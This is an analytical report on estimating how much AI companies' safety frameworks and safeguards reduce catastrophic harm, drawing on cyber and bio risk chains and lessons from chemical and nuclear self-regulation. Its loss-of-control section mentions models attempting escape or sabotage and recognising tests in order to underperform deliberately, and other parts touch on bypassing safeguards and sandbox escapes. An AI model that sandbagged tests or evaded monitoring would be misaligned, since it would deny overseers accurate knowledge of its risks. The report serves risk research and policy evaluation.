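Analysts have to decide how finely to divide an attack into steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most. But experts who estimate a narrow step may each picture a different attack, and a detailed list of attack routes leaves out any that nobody thought of.

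The estimates without AI come mostly from incident records and past cases, and experts then review the estimates. As a check, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data.

### What security experts estimated

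To estimate the harm with AI, the researchers ask experts how an AI system of a given ability would change each step. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues built nine attack scenarios and asked a panel about one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company by a group in the middle of a five-level scale of attackers. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited, nine agreed to take part.

The experts used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as a scale of AI ability. For each of five tasks per set, they assumed it was the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve, then estimated quantities such as the attackers' chance of breaking in with that system's help. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of ability, giving 50 best guesses, each with a range and a reason. They answered alone, discussed their differences in a workshop, and answered again. This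 is a version of the Delphi method, which aims to let experts learn from each other without the most outspoken one deciding the result.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chances of success. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the task.

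An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should probably give a wider range, but the experts did this unevenly. Across experts, the correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

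The researchers also asked a language model to answer as five different security experts. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. When the researchers combined the estimates for all the steps, the increase in risk was much larger with the human estimates than with the model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Only the model estimated the effect of AI in the other eight scenarios, so those results may be too low.

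To combine the experts' answers, a computer repeatedly draws a plausible value for each quantity and multiplies the values, which gives a range of results instead of a single number. Each draw takes all its values from one expert's answers. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts with a 1 percent chance of success, and another expects 1,000 attempts with a 10 percent chance. They predict 1 and 100 successes, an average of about 50. Averaging their inputs first would give 550 attempts with a 5.5 percent chance, or about 30 successes.

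In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a downloadable model, so their results are estimates of U and don't show how much any safeguard would reduce the risk.

When the researchers set their levels, the best model solved 55 percent of Cybench. Models now solve nearly all of it, so the scale has little room left to measure further progress. Current models are close to the hardest tasks, where the experts' quantitative estimates differed most.

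The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, has asked about safeguards more directly, in a study of the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic with and without them. In such a study, the fall in the median risk estimate can differ from the median cut that respondents expect. Suppose three experts put the yearly risk at 1, 2 and 5 percent without safeguards and, in the same order, at 0.1, 1.8 and 1 percent with them. The median estimate falls from 2 to 1 percent, a 50 percent cut, but the experts individually expect cuts of 90, 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 80 percent. An analyst should therefore use each person's pair of answers where the institute or its successors publish them.

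### Exposure factors

Anterola and colleagues include release conditions in this kind of calculation. They estimate the harm that a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview would add if the public had access to it, then multiply that estimate by their exposure factor for each form of access and type of attacker.

| Release condition | Exposure factor, from low-skill to state-level attackers | Added harm per year | Change from public access |
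|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 for all | $135.8 billion | +100% |
| Public access | 1 for all | $67.9 billion | – |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion | −42% |
| Selected customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | −99.5% |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Almost −100% |

To stay under a benchmark of $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent (1/67.9) of its level under public access. In the five-factor example, safety filters with an effectiveness of 0.42 would remove 14 percent of the hazard, and restricting access to selected customers, with an effectiveness of 0.995, would remove 32 percent.

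The numbers of attacks and the chances of success are illustrative priors, like the exposure factors. Anterola and colleagues scaled the calculation to an outside estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year (90 percent interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). As the cost rises across that interval, the required exposure falls from about 7.4 to 0.7 percent.

The $1 billion benchmark, taken from California's SB 53, also applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total for crimes of every size. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords, the calculation assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20 percent more with it. If 12 percent of the extra attempts succeed and each costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion, although no single theft is close to catastrophic. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use the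 $1 billion only as a rough reference.

Common crimes of this kind by the two least skilled groups of attackers account for $49.65 billion of the total, so the total hardly depends on the ability that makes Mythos Preview worrying. If the model couldn't complete AISI's simulated network attack at all, and the other estimates stayed the same, it would still add $49.9 billion a year. The calculation therefore can't distinguish a model that needs new safeguards from one that doesn't.

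It also leaves out defenders' use of AI, which probably works best against common crimes. If defenders prevented all the added harm from the two least skilled groups, $18.25 billion would remain, and exposure would have to fall to 5.5 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

The result for selected customers depends mostly on whether organized criminals can get access. Anterola and colleagues assign an exposure factor of 0.009 to the third of their five attacker groups, which carries out ransomware attacks and data theft against large companies. If more of these criminals used front companies or stolen accounts, raising the factor to 0.05, the added harm would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.05 billion and exceed the benchmark. Nobody has published the audits needed to choose between the two values.

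### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues set out the same kind of chain, with six stages from planning to avoiding detection, but don't calculate a result. In cybercrime, analysts can check their estimates of attempts, success and damage against incident records. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that analysts have no usable record for any of these, so experts can estimate all three but can't check the estimates against outcomes.

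There are no tests for preparing and spreading an agent, and results vary across the other stages. Models do very well on written questions about planning and score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology, compared with about 22 percent for human experts. Anterola and colleagues looked for an indicator that covers every stage, still distinguishes between the best models, and is trusted by more than one company, but found none.

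Help with planning can matter even while the physical stages of an attack remain very hard, because the chance of a complete attack is the product of the chances of succeeding at each stage. If AI raises the chance of succeeding at the planning stage from 40 to 80 percent, the chance of a complete attack doubles. The absolute increase is small when the physical stages are very hard, but it still matters if an attack could kill millions. A better reason for reassurance than the difficulty of the physical stages is that the planning stage can't improve much further. From 80 percent, even perfect help would multiply the overall chance by only 1.25.

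The physical stages may also be less of a barrier than a single chain of stages implies, because attackers can sometimes choose among several routes. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent. Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design to weaken these barriers, so they regard the reassurance the barriers provide as temporary.

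### Experiments with people

Researchers can measure some of the risk AI adds directly by comparing a group that has access to AI with one that doesn't. RAND did this in 2024 with teams planning hypothetical biological attacks and found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were, as Anterola and colleagues describe.

Anthropic's trials found larger effects on written laboratory protocols. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance.

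A randomized trial reported in February 2026 tested 153 novices on laboratory work instead of plans. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the whole procedure, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. The two groups were almost equal in size, so these rates correspond to four people and five, respectively. The trial was too small to settle whether AI helps. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 percent, a trial of this size would have had only slightly more than a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference.

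Individual tasks gave more data. Participants with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. The uncertainty grows quickly over several steps. If the same ratio applied to each of three tasks in a row, participants with AI would be 2.7 times as likely to complete all three, with a range from 0.4 to 18. The AI models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

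All three experiments compare a group that has AI with a group that doesn't. An experiment on safeguards would need a third group that uses the same model with safeguards switched on. The difference between the two AI groups would estimate U − S directly, although volunteers probably try less hard to get around safeguards than a determined attacker would.

### What safeguard tests measure

Companies and government institutes more often test safeguards by counting how many harmful requests get through. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 percent, for example, is the share of requests refused, so it does not measure safeguard effectiveness in a policy model, which is the share of harm prevented.

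If each attempt has an independent 8.5 percent chance of succeeding, an attacker who tries ten times has a 59 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). An attacker who finds a method that works can also reuse it and share it. Monitoring can reduce the risk by banning the account after a few tries, and an attack may need many successful requests in a row, which makes it harder to complete. A refusal rate alone doesn't show which of these effects is larger.

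Which attackers get through also matters more than how many do. Suppose 99 attackers would each cause $1 million in damage and one would cause $10 billion. If safeguards stop 90 of the 99 small attackers but miss the large one, they block 90 percent of the attacks and prevent less than 1 percent of the harm. Anterola and colleagues account for this in their exposure factors for selected customers. They assume that customer checks stop nearly all low-skill attackers but leave 9 percent of the exposure to state-level attackers.

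They divide each exposure factor into parts that auditors could measure separately:

exposure = (access × ability × volume × missed detection) + bypass.

The first four terms are the share of attackers who get access, the share of the model's ability they can still use, the share of their normal volume of requests they can still make, and the share of misuse that monitoring misses. The last term, which is added to the product of the first four, covers ways around the controls, such as theft of the model's weights or help from an insider. If the first four are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, their product is 0.03, even though none of the four safeguards is very good alone. But if the bypass term is 0.02, total exposure is 0.05, and improving the other safeguards can't bring it below 0.02, which is still above the 1.5 percent target.

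Auditors would need to know how often customer checks accept a false identity, monitoring misses misuse, people trick the model into complying, and thieves take over accounts. Anterola and colleagues warn that public data may not exist for every combination of attacker and release condition.

### Three ways to organize the evidence

The European Union's code of practice asks companies to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what those methods are. It reviews several, including two from older fields of engineering and statistics. Safety cases, which Google DeepMind's framework already requires, are a third option.

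| Method | What the analyst puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | A list of ways the system can fail and the probability of each | How likely accidents of different severity are |
| Bayesian network | A map of which events affect which, with conditional probabilities | The probability of any event on the map, which new evidence can update |
| Safety case | Claims about the system, with arguments and evidence | A reasoned conclusion that the system is safe enough for a given use |

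Probabilistic risk assessment became established with a US study of nuclear reactors in 1975. Engineers work backward from an accident to the failures that could cause it, or forward from one failure to its possible results. This works when they know the parts of the system and how each can fail. A general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody has listed, so one version of the method for AI sorts risks into broad bands instead of giving exact probabilities. The bands are poor at measuring safeguards because they span orders of magnitude, so a safeguard that halves the harm may leave the risk in the same band.

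A Bayesian network is better suited to updating estimates with test results. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a safeguard is strong and misses 5 percent of attacks, and a 30 percent chance that it is weak and misses 40 percent. The expected miss rate is 15.5 percent. Testers then make ten independent attempts, and two get through. That result is more likely if the safeguard is weak, so the chance that it is weak rises to 41 percent and the expected miss rate to about 19 percent. Real networks need many more conditional probabilities, which experts find hard to estimate well.

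*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a safety case as applying to one use of a system in one environment. It is the closest of the three to a release decision, because reviewers can challenge each claim, but it is difficult to turn into a number. If the conclusion needs ten independent claims and reviewers are 95 percent sure of each, they can be only about 60 percent sure that all ten hold. The remaining 40 percent is not the chance of disaster, because a claim can be false without causing harm. Murray and colleagues suggest using the methods together, with a risk model's estimates serving as evidence in a safety case.

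### Linked steps

Multiplying the success probabilities of each step in an attack gives the right overall probability only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90 percent chance at each of four steps, while the rest have a 10 percent chance. The average at each step is 50 percent, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. But the attackers who reach the later steps are nearly all skilled, so the true rate of complete attacks is 33 percent, more than five times as high.

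Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts to estimate each step on the condition that the previous one had succeeded. An expert who forgets the condition will still make the error. An estimate built from a chain of steps can also be far from the result of a direct test. For attacks on large companies, the step-by-step illustration by Anterola and colleagues gives a success rate of 8.4 percent, while Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in 60 percent of runs. They leave this sevenfold gap as an open question and use the 60 percent in their totals. Using the lower figure would reduce the yearly harm only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, because common crimes make up so much of it.

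Adding a second safeguard helps less if it misses many of the same attacks as the first. Two filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss 1 percent if their errors were unrelated, but 5 percent if half of the attacks that get past the first also get past the second. Filters that a company trains on similar data are likely to miss some of the same attacks.

### Attackers who adapt

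The methods mostly treat attackers' plans as fixed, but attackers respond to safeguards and can switch to a different step, a different model or a kind of attack that the analyst didn't include. Murray and colleagues choose scenarios partly by how common they have been in the past and, for simplicity, assume that attacks by unlisted routes never succeed. They defend choosing scenarios this way for forecasts of about a year, because entirely new attacks probably make up little of the risk over that time.

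The choice is harder to defend when the purpose is to measure safeguards. If a company designs its safeguards around the listed routes, they will look most effective on those routes. An analyst can test for this by assuming that some blocked attackers try another route. In the ransomware example, refusing to help attackers break in removed $115 million of harm. If attackers could still cause a third of that harm by buying stolen passwords, effectiveness would fall from 37 to 25 percent. Switching routes in this way is separate from leakage to other AI models.

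Better data on real attackers may come from AI companies' security analyses. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to these analyses, criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. Such cases can show which steps attackers want help with, but they include only the misuse that companies detect.

### Rare, very large losses

Averages based on ordinary incidents can miss most of the expected harm. If one attack in a hundred causes $10 billion in damage and the rest cause $1 million each, the expected harm is about $101 million per attack. A record of 50 attacks has a 61 percent chance of including none of the $10 billion attacks, in which case its average would be $1 million.

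Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates total damage when a few events cause most of it. They ask experts for a low, middle and high value, but the range reflects uncertainty about the average, not how much individual attacks vary. They recommend modeling extreme events separately. For catastrophic risk, modeling those events is the main task, because a framework is supposed to prevent the rare catastrophic attack and could be worthwhile even if it had no effect on the others.

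### Loss of control

Loss of control involves no attackers to count, and there is no record of it from before AI. Without AI, this harm is zero by definition, so the effectiveness of safeguards is (U − S)/U. Here U is the expected harm without safeguards and S is the expected harm with them, but nobody has a good way to estimate U.

An analyst could start estimating expected harm from four quantities: the number of times a company runs a model, the chance that a run includes a serious attempt to escape or sabotage something, the chance that monitoring and containment fail, and the resulting damage. Tests put only a loose upper limit on the chance of an attempt. If a model makes none in 1,000 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Over a million runs, that rate would mean about 3,000 attempts. The limit doesn't hold if the model recognizes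 tests and behaves differently in them. Murray and colleagues expect deliberate underperformance of this kind, along with weak testing, to matter more than any other factor in their models, because it would make every risk look smaller.

Anterola and colleagues don't try to model the harm from automated AI research, because it has no precedent. They propose stronger safeguards when an AI model makes progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. By their calculation, the improvement that led to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times as fast as the trend. A company can use this measure to decide when to act, but not to estimate how much harm its safeguards prevent.

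An analyst can at least show this uncertainty by giving safeguards against loss of control their own effectiveness value. Suppose loss of control accounts for half of the hazard in the five-factor example, and safeguards against misuse remain 70 percent effective. If safeguards against loss of control are between 0 and 90 percent effective, average effectiveness ranges from 35 to 80 percent, and the frameworks remove between 11 and 26 percent of the total hazard.

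## Whether the effect can be identified from observed data

An analyst could also look back and ask how much lower the risk is than it would have been if the same companies had no frameworks. The comparison could instead be with different frameworks, such as an Anthropic policy that still contained the promise to pause. The analyst can observe only what happened, and has to use another company or period to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

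### Why companies are hard to compare

Only twelve companies have published frameworks. With so few, a correlation between the strictness of a framework and a measure of safety has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The frameworks also vary in how often companies test, how large a safety buffer they leave, and whether they might delete a model's weights or only pause its development, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A variable that records only whether a company has a framework would not capture these differences.

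Most companies adopted their frameworks at about the same time, between the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the months after the next summit in early 2025. Models became more capable over the same period, so the effect of the frameworks is hard to separate from that of the technology. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a study of US chemical plants, point out that nearly all firms in a concentrated industry typically join a voluntary program together. Few firms are then left outside the program for comparison.

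Cautious companies may also write stricter frameworks, and they would probably have been more careful without them. Comparing them with careless companies would then overstate the frameworks' effect. A simple comparison could also make strict frameworks look harmful if the companies that adopt them have riskier operations. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that firms with unusually high emissions for their line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and pollution program. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks received SaferAI's highest scores, build some of the most capable models, and both disclosed serious incidents in 2026.

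Rivals also influence each other. Suppose a framework cuts one company's serious incidents from 10 a year to 6, and a rival that copies some of the safeguards goes from 10 to 8. The framework has prevented six incidents a year, but comparing the two companies shows a difference of only two. If frameworks work mainly by leading rivals to hold back as well, such comparisons will miss most of their effect.

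### What zero catastrophes can rule out

The outcome that matters most has not occurred. Suppose frontier models have been in use for a combined 40 model-years, for example ten models for four years each, without a catastrophe. If each model-year has an independent probability p of a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^40. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

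At 95 percent confidence, the record therefore rules out only rates above about 7 percent per model-year. For small rates, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of model-years, so ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Even at that rate, 40 models in use for ten years would have a 33 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

The record also does little to settle disagreements about the rate. If the true rate were 1 percent per model-year, 40 model-years would pass safely 67 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent if it were 0.1 percent. Someone who began by considering the two rates equally likely would raise the probability of the lower one only from 50 to 59 percent.

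Measuring the effect of frameworks would take far more data. If half of all models were under a framework that cut the yearly rate of catastrophes per model from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, a study would need about 90,000 model-years of data to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Nearly 70 catastrophes would occur in that time. Even then, the results might not apply to newer, more capable models.

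### Outcomes that could stand in for a catastrophe

Researchers could study something more common instead, but only if it predicts the harm they care about.

| Substitute | What it would have to predict | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse incidents | Attempts at mass harm, not just fraud and minor hacking | Better monitoring finds more incidents |
| Near misses, such as a model leaving its sandbox | A later escape that people can't stop | Companies record different things |
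| Release delays | Useful safety work before release | The company may be short of chips or waiting for a government review |
| Safety spending | How much harm the safeguards prevent | A company can relabel ordinary research as safety research |
| Time between internal and public use | Less harm after release, without more harm inside the company | A long gap can mean careful testing or months of poorly monitored internal use |

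The reporting problem has a precedent in the chemical industry. King and Lenox considered whether members of the industry's Responsible Care program might appear to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. They could study the program only because US plants had been reporting toxic emissions to the government since 1987, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

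Researchers could use some of these substitutes only if AI companies disclosed much more. To calculate the time between internal and public use, for example, outsiders need to know when internal use began. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes facts that developers could report about models they use internally, with redacted reports or secure audits for sensitive details. It notes that disclosure could intensify the race between developers, but describes this risk as minimal.

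A nuclear industry study shows one way to check whether a substitute measure predicts later outcomes. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed staff at 97 percent of US nuclear power plants, partly to find out whether a plant's safety culture helps predict its later performance. Researchers could survey staff at AI companies and compare one year's answers with the next year's serious incidents, but they still couldn't check whether those incidents predict a catastrophe.

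A measure that predicts catastrophes well may still not show how a framework affects them. Near misses, for example, might predict catastrophes because both are more likely at companies with very capable models. A framework that requires better-sealed test systems might then reduce near misses without reducing misuse after release.

### Comparing before and after

The simplest design compares a company's record before and after it changes its framework. Zhu's collection of frameworks supplies the dates of the revisions and each company's account of them. Comparing the texts directly is more reliable, because a company's account may leave out some changes.

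Small incident counts are a problem here too. If a company had eight serious incidents in the year before a change and four in the year after, the fall could easily be due to chance. Even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39 percent of the time.

Other changes over the same period can also look like an effect of the framework. King and Lenox found that the whole chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50 percent between 1987 and 1996. A researcher who made a before-and-after comparison of Responsible Care's members alone could have credited the program with a decline that was happening outside it too. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have reduced sulfur oxide emissions by 39 percent relative to output since 2017, but we can't tell how much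 of this the program caused without the same figure for other companies.

### Using the start of a state law

A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under the new rule:

effect = (covered after − covered before) − (not covered after − not covered before).

A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change in a group that is not. This removes trends that affect both groups equally, but it gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

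California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, which gives researchers a clear date for before-and-after comparisons. But the smaller companies exempt from its framework rules are a poor comparison group because they build different products and face different risks. Many of the covered companies had published frameworks long before 2026, so the law mainly added penalties and reporting duties. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and will apply to many of the same companies, so it won't provide a new comparison group.

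Developers also had no duty to report critical safety incidents to California before the law took effect, so researchers have no comparable record from before 2026. By contrast, King and Lenox had three years of emissions data from before Responsible Care began.

Researchers could also compare the change in one company's incidents after it rewrites its framework with the changes at the other eleven, but twelve companies are too few for even the strongest result to meet the usual 5 percent significance level. If the rewrite had no effect, there would still be a one-in-twelve chance, or about 8 percent, that the company's incidents would fall more than those at any of the others.

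### Event studies of release decisions

An event study measures how far something departs from its expected path just after an event. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) used this method on 92 accidents at US chemical firms between 1980 and 2000. They compared the share prices of 735 firms with their expected values over the five days after each accident. The firm responsible lost about 1 percent on average.

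An accident at one chemical firm lowered other chemical firms' share prices more after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands. These drops became smaller after the industry began Responsible Care, its voluntary safety program. But share prices reflect what investors expect a firm to earn, so this doesn't show that the plants became safer. The program may only have reassured the public.

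A study of AI release decisions would have the same problem if it used share prices. It could instead measure whether rivals delayed their own models or whether attacks increased after a release. But there are only about eleven known decisions, and companies choose their dates. Barnett and King started with 359 possible accidents and had to discard most, some because the firm had announced other important news at the same time. OpenAI announced it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra one day before six companies signed the White House Accord, so an analyst couldn't easily attribute a rival's reaction to either event.

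No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used any of these designs to estimate how frameworks changed AI companies' conduct. Wang and colleagues scored what companies did after making commitments to the White House, but did not estimate what they would have done without those commitments. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) looks for signs that developers who share models on Hugging Face responded to the EU's AI Act, such as new documentation. That study concerns a law rather than a voluntary framework, and better documentation would not show that the risk of catastrophe had fallen.

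### What Responsible Care achieved

The chemical industry is the best-studied comparison. Its trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, largely in response to the Bhopal disaster, and made it a condition of membership. Like most AI frameworks, the program initially required no outside check and left firms a lot of discretion. Its pollution code required ongoing reductions but didn't set an amount, and King and Lenox note that a firm could comply by using less office paper.

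In their main analysis, King and Lenox found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants of similar size and type. The difference was no longer significant when they compared each firm or plant with its own record. They found that non-members improved faster after the program began, perhaps because the public started watching them more closely. If so, the program helped the industry in a way that makes its members look worse by comparison.

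Later researchers used instrumental variables to account for differences between firms that join and firms that don't. An instrument is something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. For example, pressure on Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more willing to join, but it shouldn't directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instruments of this kind in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. An earlier version of the paper, which used a somewhat different sample and measure, had found no reduction on average and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in some calculations.

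The results for accidents were more favorable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66.

The larger figure depends heavily on the statistical model. The slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The program appears beneficial because the members' estimated rate without it is 4.31, nearly four times the non-members' rate. The main result was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents wasn't significant, even with 23,780 plant-years of data.

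From 2005, members had to get certification from an outside auditor. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that certification had no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Preliminary results from Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) suggested that it lowered members' emissions compared with those of other plants, but didn't change how fast members' emissions were falling.

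| Study | Data | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 facilities, 1987–1996 | Regression, with and without controls for fixed differences | Slower improvement by members, or no significant difference |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Instrumental variables | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Instrumental variables; matching | 2.99 or 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |
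| Li and colleagues | 1,136 facilities, 1996–2010 | Difference-in-differences for certification | No significant effect on accidents |

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest why the program might reduce accidents but not pollution. Having fewer accidents saves a firm money on liability and insurance, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention to safety. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment and brings the firm little profit. By the same reasoning, AI frameworks may do more to prevent harm to the company, such as the theft of model weights, than to stop customers from harming other people.

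Voluntary programs can also change what regulators do. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of Responsible Care had fewer planned government inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. If AI frameworks led governments to relax their own checks, modelers would have to subtract any resulting harm from the frameworks' benefit.

### The nuclear comparison

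The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the US nuclear industry set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, has a better reputation. According to INPO's account in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and most plants later had none. The industrial accident rate fell to a seventh of its earlier level.

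These figures have no comparison group, and plants would probably have improved somewhat anyway as operators gained experience. King and Lenox cite a detailed study in which Joseph Rees credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But they note that nuclear companies faced less competition than chemical firms and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act on INPO's findings. The Commission once ordered a shutdown after INPO shared its assessment. INPO's record is therefore better evidence for frameworks backed by a strong regulator than for voluntary frameworks on their own.

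### Calibrated models

The usual alternative to estimating the effect is to calibrate a model. The analyst picks parameter values that reproduce a few chosen targets, rather than finding the values that best explain a set of observations and reporting how uncertain they are. Gan calibrates the scale of the danger, the productivity of safety research and the strength of competition.

Each target determines one parameter, so his illustrative model can match all the targets exactly even if it doesn't describe the real world. But it can't match every combination of targets. If development at full speed takes less than about 13 months, or if the AI Futures Project's 40 percent figure for the risk under a ceiling is raised above about 49 percent, no level of competition makes the model's labs put half their computing power into capability research.

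Even whether a policy raises or lowers risk can depend on a model's assumptions. In Gan's model, slower development usually lowers the risk because safety knowledge has time to grow. But he shows that slower development raises the risk if three conditions hold: the danger comes only from having models in use, that danger stays the same as models become more capable, and safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. The labs then spend longer exposed to the same danger.

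Calibrated models are more useful for ranking policies under stated assumptions than for estimating the size of any one effect, especially when the ranking holds across many plausible inputs. In all of Gan's reported cases, removing the contest for the prize as the first step closes most of the gap between racing and a common rule. His ranking of risk ceilings against other limits is less reliable because it changes with how productive safety research is.

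### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how much a result changes with its inputs. Changing one input at a time can make the result look too certain. In the five-factor example, the frameworks removed 23 percent of the hazard. Suppose detection ranges from 0.4 to 0.95, compliance from 0.5 to 0.95, and average safeguard effectiveness from 0.35 to 0.8, as in the earlier estimates. With coverage and leakage unchanged, the frameworks remove

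0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.35 ≈ 4 percent

of the hazard if all three are at their lowest, and about 40 percent if all three are at their highest. If the probability of a catastrophe without frameworks is 9.5 percent, it falls to between 9.2 and 5.8 percent.

These extremes would be unlikely if the inputs were unrelated, but competitive pressure can lower all three at once, so an analyst should also run cases in which they move together.

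### When more evidence is worth having

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the decision-maker learns something first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is considering compulsory audits that would cost $10 billion. There is a 40 percent chance that existing frameworks do little, in which case audits would prevent $30 billion of expected harm. Otherwise, the frameworks already work well, and audits would prevent only $2 billion.

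Requiring audits now has an expected net benefit of

(0.4 × 30) + (0.6 × 2) − 10 = $3.2 billion.

If the government could first find out for certain whether the frameworks work, it would require audits only if they didn't, for an expected benefit of 0.4 × 20 = $8 billion. Perfect information is therefore worth $4.8 billion. A study that gave the right answer 80 percent of the time would be worth about $2.2 billion. One that was right only 60 percent of the time would be worth nothing, because the government should require audits whatever the study found. Any harm that occurs while the government waits for results must be subtracted from these values.

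Gan's scenario gives a rough estimate of what better evidence about safety research might be worth. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years under a plan that assumes low productivity, but would lose only 4.1 percent if evidence showed that productivity is at least as high as Gan assumes. If there were a one-in-three chance of finding such evidence, looking for it would save customers about 3 percent of that value on average. The evidence might instead show that productivity is too low for any rule to meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline, in which case the government would know not to promise both.
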